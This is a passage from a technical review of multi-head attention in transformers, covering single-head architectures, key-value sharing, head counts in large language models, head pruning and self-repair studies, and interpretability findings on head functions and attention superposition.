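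They also enlarged a small model with one head of size 64 in each of its 6 + 6 layers, either by adding heads and feed-forward units to the existing layers or by adding more single-head layers. The deeper models' advantage grew with the total number of heads, and the same happened with BERT. The models with added heads have the same depth as the original single-head model, but they are also larger, so comparing them with it does not isolate the effect of head count.

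A fair test would need a deep model with several heads per layer. For instance, a model with 24 + 24 layers and two heads per layer would have the same total number of heads as the 48 + 48-layer model. If it did better, the best arrangement would lie between the two extremes, as Liu and colleagues expect. In the 2017 ablation, which held depth fixed, one head did worse even though it was eight times as wide as each of Liu and colleagues' heads. The most plausible explanation of both results is that the benefit of added depth outweighed the loss of parallel heads.

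### Designs built around a single head

Some models with one head per layer are much shallower and rely on other components for part of the computation. *Single Headed Attention RNN* (Merity, 2019) adds attention to an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a memory as it goes. The LSTM handles order and local context, so attention only has to retrieve what the LSTM's memory has lost.

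Merity trained four-layer models on enwik8, a dataset of 100 million bytes from Wikipedia, and measured the average number of bits needed to encode each character. Without attention, the average was 1.330 bits. One head in the entire model lowered it to 1.076, and one head in each layer lowered it only slightly further, to 1.068. The model with four heads took 67 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 30 for the model with one, which used larger batches because it needed less memory.

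The size of the first improvement is probably misleading. Merity had not tuned the version without attention, and another LSTM without attention had reached 1.146 with slightly fewer parameters. A 12-layer Transformer-XL, which has several heads per layer, scored 1.06 with 41 million parameters, fewer than the 52 to 54 million in Merity's models. The experiment did not include a version of the model with several heads in the same layer.

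Hua, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Quality in Linear Time*, combined attention and the feed-forward network in a gated attention unit. At each position, the unit computes two vectors, $u_i$ and $v_i$, which are twice as long as the model width. One head averages the $v$ vectors, and the unit multiplies the result by $u_i$ coordinate by coordinate before mapping it back to the model width:

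$$o_i = \left(u_i \odot \sum_j a_{ij} v_j\right) W_o$$

The queries and keys have only 128 dimensions and come from a single shared vector. The weights $a_{ij}$ are squared ReLUs of the scores instead of a softmax, so they do not have to sum to one. Hua and colleagues tested changes to this design on predicting the next token and on filling in missing tokens:

| Version | Perplexity, next token | Perplexity, missing tokens | Parameters |
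|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 16.78 | 4.23 | 105M |
| Softmax weights | 17.04 | 4.31 | 105M |
| Several heads | 17.76 | 4.48 | 105M |
| No gate | 17.45 | 4.58 | 131M |

Using several heads made this layer worse. The parameter count did not change, so the heads presumably had to share the original 128 dimensions, which would have left each one very narrow. Removing the gate also made the layer worse, even though that version had more parameters. The design also gains some depth because two gated units replace one attention layer and its feed-forward network, so a 12-layer transformer becomes a model with 24 attention layers.

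Mega, the gated model from the section on depth, keeps a separate feed-forward network and adds a moving average of nearby tokens before attention. In translation, it had the same number of layers and the same width as the standard model, so additional depth cannot explain its higher score. Ma and colleagues report these results:

| Task | Transformer | Mega |
|---|---|---|
| English–German translation, BLEU | 27.97 | 29.18 |
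| WikiText-103 language modeling, perplexity | 18.66 | 18.07 |
| ImageNet image classification, accuracy | 81.8% | 82.3% |
| Long Range Arena, average accuracy | 59.24% | 88.21% |

The last comparison exaggerates the difference between the models on the same tasks. Long Range Arena has six tasks with long inputs, and the transformer's average leaves out Path-X, on which it failed. On the other five, Mega averaged 86.3%. S4, which has no attention, averaged 83.8% on those five, so scores on the benchmark depend mostly on something other than attention heads. When Ma and colleagues removed Mega's moving average in an ablation on two of the tasks, accuracy also fell sharply. The results show that one head can be enough in a strong model, but they do not isolate the effect of using only one.

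In image models, the main reason to use one head is speed. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, represented by a vector. Using several heads requires rearranging these vectors in memory, which can take a large share of the running time. *SHViT* (Yun and Ro, 2024) therefore applies a single head to about 21% of each vector's coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. An output matrix then mixes the two parts. Convolutions, which combine neighboring patches, handle local detail before each attention step and replace attention in the first of the model's three stages.

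Yun and Ro found that heads in the later layers of small image models often had similar attention patterns, and that many were not needed after training. But retraining one such model with six heads instead of three raised its ImageNet accuracy from 72.14% to 72.95%. They argue for a single head because the time it saves is better spent on more layers and width.

The largest version of SHViT reached 79.4% accuracy on ImageNet. It was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than a version of MobileViTv2, an efficient image model, and ran 3.3 times as fast on a GPU and 2.4 times as fast on an iPhone 12. Much of this efficiency comes from using fewer, larger patches. With that change alone, a simple model without any attention was 1.5 points more accurate than the earlier MobileViT-XS and five times as fast on a GPU.

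### Sharing keys and values

Many language models save memory by having the heads in each layer share one set of keys and values, or a few sets. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. With 96 heads of size 128, as in GPT-3, this takes 2 × 96 × 128 = 24,576 numbers per token in each layer. If all the heads shared one set of keys and values, it would take 2 × 128 = 256.

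Zheng and colleagues describe the main variants of multi-head attention. In multi-query attention, all heads share one set of keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, each group of heads has its own set. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed vector for each token, from which the model computes keys and values.

None of these is single-head attention, because every head still has its own queries, as *Focusing on Language* (2025) points out. Suppose two earlier tokens have the shared keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). A head with the query (4, 0) puts about 94% of its weight on the first token, and a head with the query (0, 4) does the same for the second. Each head also has its own rows in the output matrix, so the two can write what they retrieve to different parts of the residual stream. Two heads kept the roles in "Ann thanked Bob" separate in this way, and they can still do so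 when they share keys and values.

Sharing keys does limit what the heads can compare, because a score depends on an earlier token only through its key. Heads that share keys of size 64 all use the same 64 directions. In a model of width 512, eight heads with separate keys of that size could together use all 512. The number of heads and the number of key-value sets are therefore separate design choices. For example, *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025) kept 32 query heads and varied the number of key-value sets from 1 to 32.

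### Head counts in large language models

As of late 2026, no large language model appears to have just one head per layer. Recent designs have reduced the number of heads, but only from very high numbers. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model with about a trillion parameters, explains why the model has 64 heads per layer. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model with a similar architecture and the same 61 layers, has 128.

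The Kimi Team trained pairs of smaller models on equal numbers of tokens. In each pair, one model had as many heads per layer as it had layers, and the other had twice as many. Doubling the heads lowered the validation loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. In the full model, going from 64 to 128 heads would have increased the arithmetic needed to process a context of 128,000 tokens by 83%. The team decided that the small improvement was not worth the extra arithmetic.

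That increase implies that head size stays fixed, so the models with more heads probably also had more attention parameters. The extra heads alone may have helped even less. But the experiment compared many heads with twice as many, so it is not evidence that using just one would be harmless.

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) cites these findings to explain its choice of 64 heads in a model with 688 billion parameters. The later Kimi K3 has more heads. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, 69 of the model's 93 layers use a form of linear attention with 96 heads of size 128.

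At smaller scales, moderate changes in head count often make little difference. *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) found that a small transformer did about as well on two tasks with a modest number of heads as with more than three times as many. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) varied head size at a fixed total width, using a nonstandard form of attention. The difference in loss between the best and worst head sizes shrank from 0.22 in models with 29 million parameters to 0.02 in models with 309 million, and the best head size rose from 16 to 32.

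Models with similar losses can still differ in what they can do. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters and divided the same attention budget among fewer, wider heads. They changed only the layers that can attend to the whole context, a quarter of the total. The scores are averages over 13 tasks from RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, at lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

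| Head size | Heads, 0.6B model | Score | Heads, 3B model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 | 31.3 | 32 | 35.9 |
| 256 | 8 | 35.5 | 16 | 36.7 |
| 512 | 4 | 41.2 | 8 | 50.9 |

Pretraining loss hardly differed between these models, and the 3B models did about equally well on short tasks after fine-tuning. The small models' retrieval scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 4 to 8 points across three training runs, and each 3B model had only one run. Still, the models with the widest heads had the highest average score at both scales and at every text length.

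Widening the queries and keys seems to matter most. With eight heads in the 0.6B model, queries and keys of size 512 with values of size 128 gave a score of 37.8, while swapping the two sizes gave 31.3. This fits the low-rank bottleneck, since only the queries and keys determine how precisely a head can tell positions apart. *Latest Exact Match Attention* found the opposite for its own form of attention, where heads of size 64 were less accurate on a simple retrieval test.

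Tokui and colleagues also counted the heads that retrieve the requested information from the text. The 0.6B models had about six to eight such heads at every head size, which was 7% of the 96 heads of size 128 but 26% of the 24 heads of size 512. So the models with wider heads used a larger share of their attention parameters for retrieval. However, wider heads improved the results of long-context training even when the researchers froze the attention matrices during it, so part of the benefit came from how other components adapted.

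In the widest 0.6B model, four heads share a single set of keys and values in each of these layers. The study did not test a single head, so it does not show whether the improvement would continue that far or whether losing separate attention patterns would outweigh it.

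## Removing heads from trained models

Researchers can train a model with many heads and then remove some, instead of training one with few heads from the start. Removing heads takes far less computation than retraining, so researchers can test every head separately.

### Scoring the heads

To remove head h, a researcher changes its mask $\xi_h$, the variable that multiplies its term in the layer's output, from 1 to 0. The most direct measure of importance is the resulting change in the model's score, but it requires a separate run through the test data for each head. Michel and colleagues therefore rank heads by how sensitive the loss is to the mask:

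$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

The derivative estimates how much the loss would change if the mask went from 1 to 0, and one forward and one backward pass are enough to compute it for all heads. Without the absolute value, a head that lowers the loss by 0.2 on half of the inputs and raises it by 0.2 on the rest would score zero, because the opposite effects would cancel. To prune a model, Michel and colleagues normalize the scores within each layer, sort all the heads, and remove the lowest-ranked 10% at each step.

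Some later studies replace a head's output with its average over a dataset instead of with zero. The choice matters for a head that writes nearly the same vector for every input. Zeroing that head can make the model much worse because the rest of the model depends on that constant, while replacing its output with the average changes almost nothing.

### The 2019 pruning studies

Michel and colleagues removed the encoder's 96 self-attention heads one at a time from an English–French translation model with 16 heads per layer. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those raised it.

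They then kept only the best head in one layer at a time and left all other layers intact. The table shows the change in BLEU when they chose the head on one dataset and tested the model on another.

| Layer | Encoder self-attention | Cross-attention | Decoder self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | −0.57 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.31 |
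| 5 | −0.32 | −2.75 | −0.66 |
| 6 | −0.67 | −18.89 | −0.03 |

Nine of the 18 changes were not statistically significant. In BERT base, fine-tuned on MNLI, accuracy did not drop significantly for any of the 12 layers. The clear exception was the last cross-attention layer of the translation model, where one head was far too few. No later layer can retrieve information from the source sentence that this layer misses.

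Michel and colleagues could remove a much smaller share of heads when they pruned all layers together. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss in performance, or up to 60% of BERT's on an easier sentiment task. Performance fell sharply beyond that. Reducing either model to one head in every layer required retraining it or accepting a large loss in performance.

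Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed many more heads by continuing to train the model during pruning. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate $g_i$ and added a penalty for open gates to the translation loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

Gradient descent cannot minimize the number of open gates directly, because that number changes in jumps. Voita and colleagues therefore drew each gate at random from a learned distribution that can produce exactly 0 or 1. They penalized the expected number of open gates, which changes smoothly. By the end of training, almost every gate was reliably open or reliably closed, and a larger penalty weight λ closed more of them.

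Their English–Russian model had 48 encoder heads in six layers. On news and similar text, it needed only ten of them to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU, though at least two layers then had no attention left.

Most of the surviving heads had recognizable roles. Some attended to the previous or next word, and others linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. A model pruned to 17 heads still had all of these roles. When fewer heads remained, some took on a second role. For example, heads that had attended to neighboring words also began to link grammatically related words.

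### Would fewer heads have been enough during training?

The surviving heads developed in a model with many others, and the researchers or the gates then selected the most useful ones, so these results don't establish that most heads were unnecessary in the first place. Voita and colleagues tested whether they were by training new models from random weights with the same number of heads in each layer as their pruned models. This time they pruned all three types of attention, which together have 144 heads in 18 attention layers.

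| Dataset | Heads left | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and similar text (full model: 29.6) | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Film subtitles (full model: 32.4) | 104 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| | 61 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

The pruned models scored higher than those trained from scratch in every case, and the gap grew to about half a BLEU point as the number of heads fell. With 26 heads, an average of 1.4 per attention layer, the pruned model scored 0.7 BLEU below the full model and the one trained from scratch scored 1.2 below. Starting with more heads seems to help slightly, though part of the gap may come from extra training, since the pruned models had completed a full training run before pruning began.

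The remaining heads kept their original size of 64, so the experiment does not show how well one wide head would do. A model with 26 of these heads has less than a fifth of the original attention parameters. The full-width single-head model of Vaswani and colleagues came within 0.9 BLEU of their best multi-head version.

Extra heads may help partly because each is another random starting point, and nobody can tell in advance which will become useful. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller German–English model at different stages of training. After one or two passes through the data, BLEU fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, so most heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85% to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

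In the single-signal task of Sagitova and colleagues, about H − F of a model's H heads can be removed after training, where F is the number of ways the signal can vary. This leaves roughly one head for each way. If real models behave similarly, the share of removable heads depends on how many different things the test data require.

### Current language models

Researchers have a stronger reason to remove heads from large language models. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) explains that most pruning methods target feed-forward networks because these contain most of the parameters. But the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text length, so removing a few heads can save a lot of it on long inputs.

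In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) measured how many heads four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters need for different tasks. They froze the model and learned one gate between 0 and 1 for each head. After an initial fit, they trained the gates once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head that helps with the task stays on both times, and a head that interferes stays off both times. If a head makes no difference, its gate moves in the direction of the push.

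They repeated the procedure ten times for each model and task. In the table, a head counts as helpful or irrelevant if its score for that role is at least 0.5. The ranges cover the four models.

| Task | Helpful, average | Irrelevant, average | Helpful in every run | Helpful in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
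| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

Mathematics needed about twice as many heads as the other tasks. For syntax, about a quarter of the heads were enough in any one run, but almost none were helpful in every run. The models apparently contain several sets of heads that can each do the task, so a head that is irrelevant in one set may be necessary in another.

Removing heads lowers accuracy more on tests in which the model has to write out its own solution. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, pruned four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Removing the lowest-ranked 12% to 15% of heads, without retraining, cut accuracy in half. Accuracy stayed near its original level as the first heads were removed, then dropped steeply.

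Two differences in method may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that 39% of heads are irrelevant to mathematics. Nam and colleagues measured how well a model predicts a given solution, so an early mistake cannot spoil later steps. They also trained all the gates together, which accounts for interactions between heads, while Mishra ranked heads by removing them one at a time.

The ranking also depends on which tokens the loss covers. Models that reason step by step usually state the answer in their reasoning before giving it as the final answer. The final answer is then so easy to predict that removing a head hardly affects it, even if the head is essential for the reasoning. In the two smaller models, ranking heads by the loss on the final answer instead of the reasoning lowered accuracy by a further 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points.

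Perplexity, a common measure in pruning studies, can fail to reflect such damage. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, used head scores to decide which individual weights to remove, because removing whole heads had proved brittle in their early tests. After their method removed 20% of the weights, Llama-3-8B answered 70.8% of the questions in a science test correctly, compared with 43.9% after pruning with Wanda, a standard method. Yet its perplexity was worse with their method (9.6) than with Wanda (8.7). The individual test scores are noisy, though. With Wanda, the model did better on GSM8K with 20% of its weights removed than with 10%.

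A pruned model can do well on one benchmark and still lose other abilities. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) pruned heads that were redundant for a particular benchmark. The models kept or improved their score on it, but they could reproduce far fewer passages from their training data word for word. The score did not reflect this loss, which may be welcome.

Retrieval from long texts can depend on very few heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) removed 32 heads from Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of the total, and the model almost completely lost the ability to find a fact hidden in a long text. Removing the 32 heads ranked highest by an older retrieval score did much less damage, and the two sets shared only eight heads. In *SEAL* (2025), removing a single head from a 7-billion-parameter model sometimes changed its accuracy at retrieving numbers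 from long texts by 20% or more. Some removals lowered accuracy and others raised it.

### Compensation after removal

Removing heads one at a time can also make them look less important than they are. Suppose two heads can each supply the information for an answer, and the model's score for that answer is the larger of their two contributions. If each contributes 2, removing either head alone doesn't change the score, so both appear useless, but removing both lowers the score by 2.

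McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this kind of compensation in a language model. When they disabled one attention layer, a later one had a larger effect on the output and partly made up for the loss. Most other attention layers hardly changed. They had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the compensation was not simply a result of training with parts disabled.

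Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect after removing individual heads from models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between inputs, and it sometimes more than made up for the removed head. Part of it came from the final layer normalization, which scales up everything that remains if removing a head makes the residual stream's vector shorter. Another part came from a few neurons that normally counteract the head's output and do so less once it is gone.

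Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a completely dormant backup head can look identical to a useless one in any test of single heads in the intact model, including Michel and colleagues' derivative-based score. They propose removing the main heads first, then measuring how much the effect of removing each remaining head grows. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads for choosing between two names reduced the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

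Compensation may be weaker in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same type of task, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They split the effect of removing the heads that retrieve the name into separate parts:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

H is the drop in the correct name's lead, and D is the removed heads' direct contribution to that lead. R is the repair from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppress it less, B is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward networks, and N is the effect of the final normalization.

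The researchers also prevented the repair by holding the responding heads at their original outputs. The table shows the results for three of the six Pythia models they tested.

| Model size | Contribution removed | Lead lost | Lead lost with repair prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

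In the smallest model, the correct name's lead grew slightly, so the removed heads would look useless in an ordinary test. The largest model lost about two thirds of the removed heads' contribution and would have lost more without the repair. BERT base has only 110 million parameters, so strong compensation might help explain why it could lose so many heads. However, repair fell steadily with model size only when Gupta and colleagues chose the removed heads to include as many of the important retrieval heads as possible, not when they removed a random half of all heads.

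Researchers disagree about whether "repair" is the right word. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components do not react to damage at all, but follow the same rule before and after it. Instead of only removing a signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 in the intact model, through 0, to −1, where the signal has its opposite value. Within this range, the contribution of a later component was roughly a straight line:

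$$E = a + \gamma\lambda$$

If a = 1 and γ = −1, the component contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.5 when the signal is at half strength and 1 when it is gone. The component follows the same rule throughout, even though it looks like a dormant backup that switches on. In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 components tested had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well.

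That evidence comes from a single task and largely from individual neurons. Ahmad and colleagues tested attention heads on the name task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

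## How trained heads divide and share functions

Ablation measures how much a model depends on a head, but it does not show what the head does. The head's attention pattern can also be misleading. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* recounts experiments from 2019 in which researchers drastically changed attention patterns without changing the predictions, or removed strongly attended tokens with little effect. Good descriptions of heads therefore combine observation on ordinary text with interventions that test the proposed function.

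### Heads with one function

Induction heads are the best-known example. Luger and colleagues found them by measuring how much weight each head gives, at a repeated token, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, the high-scoring heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and copies it, which ends the line after the rhyme. Its OV circuit copies as in ordinary induction, but its QK circuit matches sounds instead of tokens. Other heads match translations, antonyms or the first items of two lists. The usual description of induction is therefore too narrow for these heads, although each still seems to have one function.

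A head that selects answers also turned out to be more general. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with three options. A small group of heads attended to the option the model had internally marked as correct and copied its letter. Luger and colleagues then examined an answer-selection head on ordinary text, and none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In a dialogue, for instance, the head attended to content the model was about to repeat.

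The head's key matrix mapped the internal signals involved in these cases to similar keys, even though the signals were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. The head therefore responded to them as versions of one signal, roughly "this is the relevant content". Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single function, not several as the separate signals might suggest. They have only a loose description of that function, though, and no rule precise enough to test on every example.

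Some functions depend on the same heads across settings. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) ranks the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by their effect on translation specifically. Nine of the top ten were among the 30 most important heads in all 56 language directions tested. The set of retrieval heads is less clear, since the two scoring methods in the previous section agreed on only eight of 32 heads.

### One task divided among several heads

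GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, can solve the name task from the previous section. For example, it completes "When John and Mary met, John handed a cup to" with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues worked out which heads produce this answer. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, summarize the circuit:

| Heads | Position | Function |
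|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads and induction heads | Second "John" | Record that the name has occurred before, with a signal that points to the first occurrence |
| Inhibition heads | Final "to" | Bring this information to the last position, where it reduces later heads' attention to the first "John" |
| Name movers | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its probability |

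The inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers. Suppose a name mover would otherwise score "John" and "Mary" equally, giving each half the attention weight. If the changed query lowers the score of "John" by 2, the weight on "Mary" rises to 88%.

The circuit divides the task into stages in successive layers, because each stage uses what the previous one wrote. A model with one head per layer could arrange these stages in the same order. Within each stage, the circuit has several heads with similar functions, and the backup heads from the previous section are spare name movers. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) also traces redundant paths through this circuit.

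Wang and colleagues did not know what the signal pointing to the first "John" consisted of. Kissane and colleagues found that it records whether the repeated name first came before or after "and". To test this, they took the output at the second "John" from the two attention layers that contain induction heads, and replaced it with output from other prompts. When those prompts had different names and extra text but the same order around "and", 93% of the correct name's lead remained, relative to setting the output to zero. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

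Heads that look redundant can also handle different cases. Layer 5 of GPT-2 small has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, and head 5.1 specializes in matches of two or more tokens with earlier text. Kissane and colleagues measured how much attention each head gave the token that induction would predict. When only one token matched, head 5.1 gave the predicted token less than 0.3 of its attention, compared with about 0.7 for head 5.5. When two or more tokens matched, head 5.1 also exceeded 0.7. In real text with a two-token match, changing the first of the two tokens cut head 5.1's attention to the predicted token from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave it 0.43.

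In larger models, a group of heads may share a function. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tests a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chains of linked lines. Removing ten heads that attend from one link to its parent cut accuracy on eight-line problems from 95% to 55%, while removing ten random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 94%.

### Heads with several functions

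Luger and colleagues describe a head in an early layer of Haiku that researchers first identified as a line-width counter. At a line break, it attends to the previous line break and helps compute the length of the line. On ordinary text, it also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and of years. Haiku splits 1776 into "1" and "776", for example, and the head attends from the second part to the first.

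To check whether the three behaviors are distinct inside the head, the researchers plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most. The behaviors formed separate clusters in every plot, and few examples fell outside them. But the description was still incomplete, because when they tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They had not found this cutoff from the attention patterns or from analyzing individual examples.

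Other heads are harder to divide into functions. One in a middle layer attends to items that do not belong. In 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when one was actually elsewhere, the head attended from the country's name most strongly to the foreign city 98% of the time. On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". The tokens alone could not explain this, because the head was responding to information about Zambia that an earlier head had written at that position.

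Kissane and colleagues surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a vector as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, or feature, ideally corresponds to one recognizable property. The researchers trained one autoencoder per layer and used it as follows:

1. They joined the weighted averages from a layer's 12 heads, each of length 64, into one vector z of length 768.
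2. The autoencoder approximated this vector as $z \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where b is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are the learned directions, and most of the coefficients $f_i$ are zero for any given token.
3. The researchers cut each direction into 12 slices, one per head. A head's share of a feature is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices.

For example, if a feature has one slice of length 3, one of length 1 and ten of length 0, the head with the longest slice has a 75% share. For each head, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features in which its share was largest. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads have at least two functions.

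They checked one case without the autoencoder. Judging by its features, head 10.2 seemed to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and to predict the random-looking characters at the end of image links. In separate tests of the two tasks, removing head 10.2 hurt the model more than removing any other head in its layer.

The 90% estimate is much less certain than this example because it depends on which features the researchers considered related. It could be too high, since features that seem unrelated can belong to one function, as in the answer-selection head. It could also be too low, since a head with ten similar features may still have a rarer function. But heads named after a single function often turn out to have others. Successor heads, for example, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*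 (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these heads also complete acronyms, copy tokens and help predict larger numbers.

### Attention superposition

A head with several functions is called polysemantic. Attention superposition is the stronger hypothesis that a model has more attention functions than heads and spreads them across its heads, so that no head matches one function. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. Its output has many dimensions, so it can write information about years in one direction and about line widths in another, and later layers can tell them apart without information from other heads. A neuron in a feed-forward network writes in only one direction, so the model needs other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

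Researchers first studied the hypothesis in toy models. One task used patterns like "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", which a single head confuses. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that each pattern sharing a first word therefore seemed to need its own head. A model with fewer heads than patterns would then have to use superposition.

But Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describes how two heads can handle many such patterns. The first head always attends to the current word and predicts the ending that fits it. The second head cancels that prediction unless "keep" is present:

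| Text so far | First head | Second head | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep in" | Raises "mind" | Attends to "keep" and writes nothing | Raises "mind" |
| "keep at" | Raises "bay" | Attends to "keep" and writes nothing | Raises "bay" |
| "in", without "keep" | Raises "mind" | Attends to "in" and lowers "mind" equally | None |

Trained models split the patterns between the heads less neatly. Because the task has such a simple solution, Anthropic was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right description.

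Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) presents a clearer example, in which two heads have to imitate five. Each of the five original heads has a fixed OV matrix $O_f$ and receives a random attention pattern $A_f$ for each input. The model learns how much of each original head to put into its two heads, and it uses the same proportions for the patterns and the OV matrices. If the vector $m_f$ lists the two proportions for original head f, multiplying out the sums gives the combined output:

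$$\sum_{f,g} (m_f \cdot m_g)\, A_f\, x\, O_g$$

The terms with f = g are the desired ones, and the rest are interference, in which one head's pattern moves information through another's OV matrix. Interference would vanish if all the vectors $m_f$ were perpendicular to each other, but in two dimensions only two vectors can be. Five unit vectors evenly spaced around a circle have dot products of 0.31 between neighbors and −0.81 between non-neighbors.

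Interference does little harm if most entries of the attention patterns and OV matrices are zero, because the unwanted products are then usually zero too. This fits the result that superposition appeared with sparse OV matrices but generally not with dense ones. The toy model is still much simpler than a real attention layer, since it is given the attention patterns instead of computing them from queries and keys with a softmax. *Gated Attention Blocks* proposes an architecture that removes one kind of interference between heads, but it has also been tested only in toy models.

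### Evidence from language models

In real models, nobody knows the true functions in advance. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, therefore tested the hypothesis indirectly. They trained a multi-token transcoder, which imitates an attention layer with a large set of learned features. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder computes how active each feature is at every position.
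2. Each feature has its own fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns, which moves its activity to other positions.
3. A decoder adds the feature's output direction there, in proportion to the activity that arrives.

The researchers used 100,000 features to imitate one layer of an 18-layer model. They then trained a version in which each feature could use the pattern of only one head. At the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features per token, and its features more often connected unrelated tokens.

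Jermyn and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence for superposition. Some gap was to be expected, because a feature that can mix patterns can also use just one. Mixing also allows subtraction, and many features combined positive attention to the current token with negative attention to the previous one. A better fit with mixtures therefore does not prove that the original model spreads each function over the same heads.

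Functions may also span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the values of all heads in layers 4 and 10 together. It used about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same combined error.

As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. A convincing example would be a behavior that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are studied together. The heads that track line widths in Haiku work as a group, but they do not qualify because each one is understandable by itself.

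### Replacing heads with smaller units

Sparse autoencoders describe what an attention layer writes, but not why it attended to certain positions. He and colleagues instead train a replacement for the whole layer, called low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa. It consists of many small units, each of which is a simplified attention head:

1. The unit computes attention weights with a QK circuit as large as an original head's. Groups of 64 or 128 units share one such circuit to save parameters.
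2. It reads a single number from each position and averages these numbers with the attention weights.
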